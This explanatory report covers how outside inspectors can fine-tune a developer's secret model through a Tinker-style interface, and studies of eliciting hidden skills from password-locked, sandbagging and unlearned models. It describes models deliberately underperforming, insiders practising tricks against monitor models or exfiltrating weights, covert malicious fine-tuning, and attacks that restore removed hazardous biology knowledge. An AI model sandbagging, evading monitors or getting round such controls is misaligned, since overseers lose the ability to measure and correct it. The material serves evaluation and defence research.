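# Fine-tuning a developer's hidden AI model on an inspector's behalf: what it reveals, what it leaks and how the run can be checked

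## How an outsider can train a model without holding its weights

Inspector-directed fine-tuning is a way to test an AI model. An outside inspector designs a short course of further training, the model's developer runs it on its own computers, and the inspector then measures what the model can do. The developer never hands over the weights, which are the numbers that determine what the model does. The inspector may be a private testing firm or a government institute, and in the hardest case it works for a rival company or state.

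The method addresses a weakness of ordinary testing, in which outsiders send a model prompts and read the replies. Those replies can fall well short of what the model could do. The developer may have trained the model to refuse the request, the tester may not have found the right wording, or the model may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on a test deliberately or by its developer's design. In each case the model has a latent capability, an ability that its weights already support but that ordinary prompting does not show. Bringing out such abilities to measure them is called elicitation. A little further training can reveal more than a clever prompt because it changes the weights themselves.

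Training a model normally requires a copy of its weights, which an owner has good reason to refuse, since anyone with the weights has the model. But training on someone else's machines through a narrow interface is already a commercial product. In October 2025 Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models remotely. Tinker works on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so secrecy is not at stake. But it divides the work between user and server much as an inspector and an owner would need to.

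### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The weights, billions of numbers in a large model, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights to reduce a chosen measure of error, called the loss.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* gives the usual loss as L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(x)], where p_θ(x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the example answer x, and E is the average over examples. If the answer is a single token and the model assigns it a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69.

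The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the step is θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. A fine-tuning job is a short run of these steps on a model that has already finished its main training.

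Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In one version that Tinker supports, the loss is −Σ (p_θ(x)/q(x))·A(x), summed over the tokens of the attempts. Here q is the probability the model gave a token when it made the attempt, and p_θ is the probability it gives that token now. The advantage A is positive for attempts the trainer wants to encourage and negative for the others. Trainers often calculate A by scoring several attempts at the same problem and subtracting the mean score from each. If one attempt in four succeeds, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. If no attempt succeeds, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. An inspector who suspects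 a thoroughly hidden ability may therefore have to start with supervised examples and switch to reinforcement learning once the model sometimes succeeds.

Such jobs can be short and cheap. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives recent figures for Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines trained in-house. On an investment-analysis task, 75 steps of reinforcement learning brought the model to the level its predecessor had reached after 200. In another demonstration, Inkling 2 Small wrote the tests, prepared the data and fine-tuned a much smaller model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426, and the smaller model's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%. Thinking Machines reported both results itself and chose the tasks.

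### A session on Tinker, call by call

A Tinker user writes a script that runs on an ordinary machine without graphics processors. According to the overview in Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the script contains the data, the loss function and the training loop, while the company's servers hold the model and do the heavy computing. Suppose the user wants to find out how well a model can answer multiple-choice questions in some field after a little training.

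To start the session, the user requests an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, and names the base model, for instance Qwen3-8B. The server then sets up the adapter. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the common method for adapters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes it as replacing each weight matrix W with W′ = W + γBA, where A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base.

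Next the user sends a batch of examples with a call named `forward_backward`. Each example holds the tokens of a question and its wanted answer. In the forward pass the server runs the model, computes the log-probability of the wanted tokens and uses it to compute the loss. In the backward pass it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's weights and adds it to a running total on the server. The gradient itself appears to stay on the server, which matters a good deal when the base model is secret, but the company's documentation is not quite consistent on this. The reference for these calls, Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, lists gradients among the outputs. The more detailed entry, Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput*, lists the loss function's outputs for each example and some summary metrics, and has no field for gradients.

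The user can choose a ready-made loss by name or write a new one. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how the server and the user's machine split the calculation for a new loss. The server runs a forward pass and returns log-probabilities. The user's machine computes the loss from them, along with its derivative with respect to each log-probability, and sends those derivatives back. The server then multiplies each log-probability by the matching derivative, adds up the products and takes the gradient of that sum, which by the chain rule equals the gradient of the user's loss. This takes 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary call and up to three times as long.

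The server needs little information to train the model on a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, with the rest going to other tokens, and B is correct. A sensible loss uses only the probabilities of the four letters and comes to −ln(0.10/0.20), or 0.69. Its derivatives with respect to the four log-probabilities are 0.25, −0.50, 0.15 and 0.10, and the server receives only these four numbers and the tokens they belong to. The user's formula stays on the user's machine, but this gives it little privacy, because anyone who watches the traffic can tell from the one negative number which answer the user wants.

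The important security feature is that the user's code does not run on the machine that holds the weights. The exception, described in the current version of the reference, is a registered custom loss that the server runs by itself in a single pass. An owner of secret weights would want to know exactly what such a loss may contain before enabling this option.

The model doesn't change until the script calls `optim_step`, which applies the accumulated gradient to the adapter. The user sets the learning rate in the same call. The usual optimiser is Adam, which scales each update using a running record of earlier gradients. The loop then repeats with a fresh batch. At any point, the script can sample answers from the current model to measure how the ability grows from step to step.

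At the end of a session, the user may export the trained weights and receive a temporary download link for each file, as Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains. To run the result elsewhere, the user combines the adapter with the public base model, either by loading both together or by permanently adding BA, suitably scaled, to W.

### How large an adapter is

A weight matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns contains d_out × d_in numbers. In an adapter of rank r, matrix B has d_out rows and r columns, and matrix A has r rows and d_in columns, so together they contain r(d_in + d_out) numbers. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and a rank of 16, the adapter adds 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 numbers to the original 67,108,864, or 0.39%. For any square matrix of width d, the fraction is 2r/d. The following table gives the figures for the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at two bytes per number.

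| Rank | Numbers added | Share of the original | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.024% | 32 KiB |
| 16 | 262,144 | 0.39% | 512 KiB |
| 32 (Tinker's default) | 524,288 | 0.78% | 1 MiB |
| 256 | 4,194,304 | 6.25% | 8 MiB |
| Original matrix | – | 100% | 128 MiB |

The proportions are similar over a whole model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, and Thinking Machines counts 3 million numbers in a rank-1 adapter for it and 700 million in a rank-256 adapter.

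Thinking Machines' experiments suggest that so small an addition can usually bring out everything that full training would. On Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, adapters did as well as full fine-tuning when the supervised datasets were small or medium-sized, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. As a very rough rule, according to the company's *LoRA Primer*, an adapter should contain at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the example answers. At rank 32, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has close to 90 million numbers. The answers in an inspector's few thousand worked examples would contain far fewer tokens than that.

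In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. One explanation is that a score gives the model very little information per attempt. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so if each attempt yields one bit, the whole run provided about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has nearly ten times that many numbers.

These findings come from a company that sells training with adapters. Its tests covered instruction-following and mathematical or other reasoning, but no ability that a developer had tried to hide. Adapters need a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and people who keep the lower rate often wrongly conclude that adapters work badly. An inspector who made that mistake would report that a model lacks an ability when the learning rate had simply been too low.

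Adapters also keep the owner's costs down. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as sampling from the same model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more. One copy of the base model can also serve many users' adapters at once.

### Services that accept only data

In most hosted fine-tuning before Tinker, the customer uploaded examples, the company ran its own algorithm on them, and the customer got access to the tuned model on the company's servers. OpenAI writes the algorithms itself and lets the customer pick one of three methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

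If a data-only job fails to bring out an ability, the model may lack it, or the owner's algorithm may suit the task badly. The inspector cannot try another loss or watch each step to find out which. Unlike Tinker, though, these services allowed outsiders to train models whose weights are secret.

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost the ability to create jobs on 7 May 2026, and those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Google was still offering fine-tuning in July 2026, when Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* described how to create a job for its Gemini models. An earlier edition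 of Google Cloud's documentation allowed customers up to 10 million text examples but gave them little choice of method, with only four adapter sizes.

The Tinker style of interface has spread to more models and other companies. Tinker began with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families, and Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the company had added more than 20 others by the first anniversary, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion weights. Fireworks AI sells a compatible training client, and Baseten and the server described in Together AI's *API Reference* offer the same calls. Fireworks and Together also support training all the weights, so the interface does not depend on adapters.

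Models on Tinker generally have public weights, including Thinking Machines' own. *Inkling* (2026) announced the first of the company's models and the release of its full weights. Inkling 2 Small may have been a brief exception. 智东西 reported that the company announced it on 6 November 2026 and would release the weights the following week. If Tinker already offered the model before then, its users were training a base model that they could not yet download.

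An inspector of a secret model would need to combine the two designs. The developer would keep the weights secret, as OpenAI and Google do, and the inspector would control the loss, the settings and the training loop, as users do on Tinker.

### Redwood Research's case for the interface

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues for putting such an interface in front of secret weights. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, was one of the first users of Tinker and, as the article discloses, received free early access in exchange for bug reports. The article is concerned with protecting AI companies from their own staff and from AI systems that do research inside those companies. The author guesses that about 90% of the researchers at leading developers whose work involves fine-tuning do it with scripts on machines that have access to the weights.

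That arrangement gives a researcher much more access than the work requires. The script can save a copy of the weights, which the researcher can then take out in fragments, one at a time. The researcher can also read the model's architecture, and can train and run the model without leaving a log, for example to practise tricks against a model that the company uses as a monitor. With an interface like Tinker's, the researcher would have to break into the server to do any of this, and a company can defend a server far more easily than it can police everyone who has the weights.

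Redwood claims that the majority, and perhaps the vast majority, of machine-learning research at the leading companies could be done either through such an interface or on models that aren't dangerous. Most research on reinforcement learning, on training environments and on the effect of training on a model's personality could go through the interface directly. Other work needs closer access to a model, but not to a dangerous one. For instance, researchers can mostly study pre-training on small models, and can usually do performance engineering on early and weak versions of large ones. For inspectors, only the interface is of much use, because they want to know what one particular powerful model can do, and they can't learn that from a small substitute.

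According to the article, these calls do not provide the access needed for research into what happens inside a model as it computes. The interface may also be less efficient than direct training because each step requires messages back and forth across a network, although serving many users in one batch improves efficiency. Redwood does not know which effect is larger.

A more serious limit is covert malicious fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model to behave badly with data that look harmless to the owner's monitors. Redwood thinks it is unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this. It also doesn't expect the interface to suit everyone. The author would count the change as a big win even if a tenth of researchers still needed the weights, because the company could watch those few more closely. That standard is reasonable for reducing risk among employees but too weak for a rival's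 inspector, because the owner could lose the model through a single successful theft.

### When the base model is secret and the user works for a rival

In Redwood's setup, the researcher works for the company and mostly shares its purpose. The company runs the server honestly because it wants the research to succeed. Rivals have neither a common employer nor a common purpose, so the owner must suspect the inspector of trying to take something away, and the inspector must suspect the owner of rigging the test.

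Some of the calls then need to change, most clearly the one that downloads the adapter. An adapter can't be used to run the model without the base, as AWS notes of its own adapters, so an inspector who lacks the base could run no tests with the file beyond those possible by sampling on the server. The file might also reveal something about the secret weights, so an owner would probably remove this call first.

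Removing it does not stop the interface from revealing information about the model. The inspector must know how the model splits text into tokens to prepare examples, and custom loss functions require the server to return log-probabilities. Tinker returns some summary metrics only for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised parts, so a rival who saw those metrics would learn something about the architecture. The inspector also has to sample from the model to get answers it can measure.

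Secrecy also removes the inspector's best check, which is to compare the server's answers with those of an independent copy. A Tinker user who doubts the service can do this by downloading the adapter and attaching it to the public base model. When the base is secret, the owner could run fewer steps than the inspector ordered, cut the learning rate to a tenth or train a weaker model in place of the one under inspection, and still report a plausible falling loss. An owner whose model has a forbidden ability has far more to gain from this than a commercial host does.

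Another difficulty is that the inspector has to send the training examples to the model's owner. Thinking Machines promises customers that they own their content and that it never trains on it. The same promise from a rival would be less trustworthy, and an owner who kept the inspector's questions could prepare the next model for them. A company's safeguards can also get in the way, because the company can treat training data about weapons as a sign of abuse, and an inspector may have to send such data to measure the model's ability in that area.

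Whether owners should accept this kind of inspection, and whether inspectors should rely on it, depends on the answers to three questions:

- **Elicitation.** How much latent capability does a small training budget bring out, and can the inspector tell an ability that was already there from one that the training has just taught?
- **Leakage.** How much could the inspector carry away, whether in adapters and returned numbers or in the model's own answers?
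- **Honest execution.** How can the inspector know that the owner trained the right model in the agreed way, and how can the owner know that the inspector did only what the two had agreed?

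## Password-locked models: how few examples bring out a hidden skill

Elicitation methods are hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows how much of its ability is hidden. If fine-tuning raises a score from 30% to 50%, it may have brought out the whole ability or only a small part of it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got round this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly otherwise, then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password. They could measure a model's real ability at any time by entering the password, so they could score each attempt against it.

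They distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of prompts. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get those answers, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A password-locked model possesses a skill that it does not exhibit without the password.

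### How the lock works

The experiment needs a strong model to hold the hidden skill and a weak model for it to imitate. The researchers first fine-tuned the weak model on the strong model's answers, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. They then fine-tuned the strong model on a mixture of two kinds of example:

D_lock = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

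Here x is a problem, and the plus sign joins pieces of text. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about fluffy rugs, so that the model would learn to respond only to the correct password, not to any odd addition.

The researchers set aside separate problems for locking the model, for unlocking it and for the final test. The score without the password, before any unlocking, is the floor, and the score with the password is the ceiling. The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is then

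(score after fine-tuning − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 10%, a ceiling of 50% and a score of 46% after fine-tuning, for example, the share is 36/40, or 90%.

### What each task required

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the model on four realistic tasks, which were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. They graphed the results without giving the shares as numbers, so the last column of the table follows their verbal descriptions.

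| Task | Locked model | Weak model imitated | Source of good demonstrations | Demonstrations needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Often one for most of the skill | Close to the ceiling |
| Mathematics (12,500 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Often one for most of the skill | Close to the ceiling |
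| Criticising code (3,726 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques by GPT-4 | A few | Large gap remained |
| MMLU (15,439 questions) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key | A few hundred | Close to the ceiling |

Outside MMLU, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The gap in the critique task probably came from the demonstrations. The researchers had trained the strong model with reinforcement learning, which made it better at critiques than supervised training on the reference critiques could have. When they used the strong model's critiques as demonstrations, the score came very close to the ceiling.

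Training on a few examples still took many steps. With k demonstrations, for k below 256, the researchers went through the set 256/k, 512/k or 1,024/k times, so when they had only one demonstration, the model trained on it at least 256 times. They chose among these three settings by test score, which slightly inflates the results. A supervised run on one of the writing tasks still took only about an hour on a single H100 processor, so computing time hardly matters for an inspector, who is limited by the supply of good examples.

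On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers also raised the score a little, although those answers contained nothing worth learning. This suggests that the locks were somewhat fragile, but the effect was much too small to account for the main results.

### Poor demonstrations, and skills the inspector never demonstrated

An inspector may have no expert answers to train the model on. To imitate this, Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the good demonstrations with answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, probably because they found it hard to copy all of its errors, but they often remained far below their full ability. More demonstrations of the same quality did not help. The researchers point out that this weakens a test Anthropic reported in 2024, which looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it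 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score in such a test may reflect the limits of the model that wrote the demonstrations.

Demonstrations on a narrow range of subjects did far better. The researchers sorted the mathematics problems by topic and by difficulty, and the MMLU questions into four groups of subjects. They fine-tuned the model on 512 examples from one group and tested it on the others. It usually recovered as much of its hidden skill as it did when trained on examples from every group, though on MMLU this varied by subject. They also locked one model on both mathematics and code, and found that examples of either could unlock the other.

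The transfer persisted when each group had its own password, so that unlocking biology, for example, should not have affected law. This test was easier to pass than it sounds because the separate locks worked less well. Models with separate locks did better without the password, and worse with it, than models with a single lock. The finding is still useful to an inspector who must give its examples to the model's owner, because the inspector could use ordinary problems as examples and keep the sensitive questions for the test.

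### When there is only a scorer

An inspector can sometimes recognise a good answer without being able to write one, for instance by checking whether a program passes its tests. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, scoring correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0.

The researchers' simplest method was expert iteration. In each round, the locked model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, a checker scored the attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best 64, breaking ties at random. They repeated this for 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts. They also ran repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation. In each of these rounds, the model made two attempts at each of 1,100 problems, and they trained it on the pairs in which one attempt was right and the other wrong. Both methods recovered most of the hidden skill at writing and criticising code.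 A run took about three processor-hours. The researchers found it hard to get PPO, a third and very common algorithm, working at all.

The results depended heavily on how bad the locked model was at the start. The mathematics model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very poor at mathematics, so it rarely produced a right answer and recovered less of its hidden skill. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning failed because it had no right answers to reinforce.

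The arithmetic of one round explains why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 640 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^640. This is over 99% when p is 1%, about 47% when p is 0.1%, and only 6% when p is 0.01%. In a round without a success, the 64 "best" answers are all wrong. After Greenblatt and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on answers of intermediate quality, reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps.

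Hidden skills may be harder to bring out in real models. The weak model in these experiments had learned from the strong model's answers, so even its poor attempts contained some signal for training to reinforce.

### Harder locks

These results may also overstate how easily a lock can be removed, because the locks were themselves created by fine-tuning, which earlier research had found often changes a model only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small transformers of 18 million weights, which had to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Models that had the lock from the first step of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent as models that learned the task first and got the lock afterwards. That is still a small number of demonstrations, but these models were hundreds of times smaller than the 7-billion-weight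 models in the main experiments.

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made tougher test models for *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a comparison of elicitation methods. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues describe and retest these models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026). One type has an ordinary password lock, except that without the password it gives wrong answers instead of imitating a weaker model. The other adds circuit breaking, further training that changes the model's internal activity as well as its output when the password is absent. Each type has two versions, one built on a base Mistral model and one on a version tuned to follow instructions.

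The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Niyigaba and colleagues reached without the password, followed by the standard deviation over five runs (±). In five-shot prompting, the prompt includes five correctly answered questions. Prefilling starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer, and noise injection adds small random numbers to all the weights.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
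|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five-shot prompting | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Noise injection | 16 ± 3 | 16 ± 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39 ± 12 | 21 ± 11 | 55 ± 5 | 34 ± 11 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 ± 17 | 18 ± 4 | 58 ± 2 | 29 ± 11 |

Noise injection failed on every model. Circuit breaking blocked five-shot prompting on both versions and prefilling on one. Surprisingly, fine-tuning did worse than a simple prompt on both ordinary password locks, the kind that Greenblatt and colleagues had found easy to open.

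The number of training examples probably explains much of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments, and apparently here as well, on benchmarks of multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for MMLU. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence of what an inspector with several hundred examples could do. It does show that fine-tuning should be used in addition to careful prompting, since neither method was better on all four models. The circuit-broken instruct model was the hardest case, and no method in the study got it above 40%.

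### Fine-tuning in the 2026 study

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested recent models that had no lock in their weights. An instruction in the prompt gave each model an incentive to answer wrongly. The researchers fine-tuned the models on correct answers to see whether this would stop the wrong ones. The next table gives their MMLU accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Adapter, 4 examples | All weights, 4 examples | All weights, 16 examples |
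|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 65 ± 5 | 68 ± 9 | 68 ± 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 57 ± 11 | 64 ± 19 | 74 ± 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 60 ± 6 | 62 ± 7 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 74 ± 12 | – | – |

Four examples were enough for large gains, even on multiple-choice questions. An instruction in the prompt is evidently easier to override than a behavior trained into the weights. Adapters did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on all three models where the study compares them, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

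With four examples, the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B was 19 percentage points on MMLU and 32 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With 16 examples, it fell to 2 points and 1 point. An inspector who ran only one job on four examples could easily get an unusually low score and wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill. Running several jobs, or using a dozen more examples, would remove most of this risk with little extra work.

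The demonstrations all came from MMLU, but scores also rose on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Fine-tuning an adapter on four general-knowledge answers raised Llama-3.3-70B's WMDP score from 14.5% to about 58%. This is evidence that the earlier finding on transfer also holds for much larger models, at least when the model is following one general instruction to underperform.

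The study mainly tested a different method, which works on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The researchers recorded the output of every head while the model answered questions honestly and again while it sandbagged. They then switched off heads whose outputs were less correlated with those of related heads during sandbagging. On Mistral-24B this alone raised MMLU accuracy from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads did not help. Training a small correction for each chosen head on four examples raised accuracy to 71%, with a standard deviation of only 3 points. On both versions of the password-locked models, the same method reached 52%, well above ordinary fine-tuning.

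The method needs more than four examples in total, because the researchers used hundreds of questions to choose the heads. It also requires taking readings from inside the model and altering individual heads, and an interface like Tinker's doesn't allow either.

### Why a few examples can be enough

The usual explanation is that selecting a behaviour takes less information than teaching it. A password-locked model already contains both the good and the bad behaviour, so training only has to make the good one the default. To teach a skill from scratch, the examples must supply all of its content.

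Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a quantity measured in bits. A model's loss on an example, with the logarithm taken to base 2, is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. The method records the loss on each new example just before the model trains on it, and adds these losses up. It then subtracts what the same number of fresh examples would cost under the finished model:

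EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n·L_test(θ*)

Here θ_{i−1} stands for the weights just before example i, ℓ is the loss on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the average test loss of the finished model. The result, the excess description length (EDL), measures how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the examples.

Suppose a model at first gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, which is a loss of 2 bits per question. If the ability is latent, a single example might raise the probability of the right answer to 0.9 on every later question, reducing the loss to 0.15 bits. The total loss over ten examples is then 2 + 9 × 0.15, or 3.35 bits, and subtracting 10 × 0.15 leaves an EDL of 1.85 bits. If instead the model has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.15 over 10,000 examples, the average excess is about 0.92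 bits and the EDL is over 9,000 bits. The model that had to learn the subject has absorbed about 5,000 times as much information, though both start and finish with the same scores.

*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It reports that a few bits from one example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance, while teaching a comparable skill took orders of magnitude more bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many weights training could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Even a rank-1 adapter has far more weights than that.

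The information argument gives only a minimum number of examples, and actual training may need many more. In principle, a few multiple-choice answers could distinguish a model that gets most questions right from one that guesses. But each answer is a single letter, and the model can memorise a few of them without changing how it answers other questions. A page of working code is harder to memorise and contains far more evidence of the wanted behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this difference is why MMLU needed so many more demonstrations than their other tasks.

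An inspector could calculate EDL from the log-probabilities that a Tinker-style interface returns, provided the owner reports them honestly. Donoway and colleagues warn that the first examples may teach a model only the expected answer format, so a quick early rise in the score may not reflect any ability in the subject. EDL also depends on the training method, so a badly chosen learning rate would change the result.

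### When no human can demonstrate the skill

Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations do not exist, as when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts. Supervised fine-tuning would then teach the model to answer like the experts. The model might end up somewhat better than the experts, as the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, but still perform far below its full ability. The inspector would see a modest score and have no password to unlock the model's full ability for comparison.

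Reinforcement learning could in principle go further, but only if someone can score answers that no human could have written and the model sometimes produces a good one. Scoring is realistic for code with automatic tests, but much less so for a plan to make a pathogen, which nobody can safely try out. The second condition could fail if the model consistently withheld its good answers. Training first on the best human demonstrations might help, but none of these experiments tested this on an ability that no demonstrator had, because GPT-4 or an answer key could always supply good answers.

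Password locks may also be easier to undo than the kinds of hiding that inspectors fear most. The researchers deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it was readily available once the lock was removed, whereas a real hidden skill might be less prominent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that skills may be harder to elicit from models that underperform because of goals they developed in training, or because they reason during the test that they should. A developer who wanted to deceive an inspector could also train the model to resist fine-tuning, a defence that Greenblatt and colleagues mention but did not test. Their results are strong evidence that a small amount of training can recover a skill that someone can demonstrate, but failing to find a skill is much weaker evidence that the model does not have it.

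## Unlearned and filtered models: telling hidden knowledge from newly taught knowledge

Researchers who password-lock a model know that the skill is there because they hid it themselves, but an inspector doesn't know what a secret model already holds. If the model answers 26% of the questions correctly before a fine-tuning job and 60% afterwards, the job may have uncovered knowledge that was already in the weights, or the training examples may have taught it. Donoway and colleagues note that scores alone don't cleanly separate these two cases. The distinction matters because finding hidden knowledge tells the inspector something about the owner's model, and perhaps about the owner's honesty, while newly taught knowledge shows only what someone could add with the same data.

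The training method alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning revealed hidden knowledge or taught new knowledge. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough supervised examples can give a model behaviours it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviours it already had.

Models with a known history offer better evidence. Some learned hazardous material in pretraining and then went through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove it. Others were never trained on the material because the developer filtered it out. If the two kinds respond differently to fine-tuning, an inspector could use the difference to interpret the response of a model whose history is secret.

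### Suppressed knowledge returns within a few steps

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. They saved eight versions for each method and added one published model, then attacked all 65 models in 11 ways.

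Five attacks changed only the prompt. Three searched automatically for effective strings of tokens, one used another language model to repeatedly refine a phrase added to the prompt, and one used a prompt that a person wrote. The six tampering attacks changed the model itself. Two added optimised disturbances to its internal activity, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. Of those three, one trained all the weights, one trained an adapter, and one trained an adapter on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same version of each attack had to work for all questions, so it could not succeed by pushing the model towards one particular answer.

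The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent for the best version from each method. Guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | What it does to the model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on hazardous text | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | Disturbs activity on hazardous text | 26 | 34 | 57 |
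| RMU with adversarial training | Does the same under simulated attack | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | Pushes activity towards random noise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | Trains it to imitate ignorance | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | Redirects activity on hazardous text | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | Trains it against simulated fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | Removes selected parts of its activity | 31 | 32 | 64 |

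TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, and it did so by badly damaging the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original. For every method that left the model usable, the best attack reversed more than 30 percentage points of the suppression.

Che and colleagues also gave each model an unlearning score, which rewards lost hazardous knowledge and penalises lost general ability:

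S = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U is an average of three general tests, and the primes mark the model after unlearning. For circuit breaking, the loss of hazardous knowledge was 0.44 and the loss of general ability was 0.01, so S = 0.43/0.45, or 0.96 out of a possible 1. Despite this near-perfect score, tampering brought the model's accuracy back to 66%. A test using only prompts would have missed nearly all of this recoverable knowledge.

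Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, on 128 examples or fewer, although their list of settings includes some runs of 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect their most striking result, which came from a single gradient step. Updating all the weights once on 64 short passages raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages came from a collection of harmless biology papers and contained at most 32,768 tokens in total. So little text, chosen to leave out the hazardous material, could hardly have taught the models the answers, so they must have had the knowledge already.

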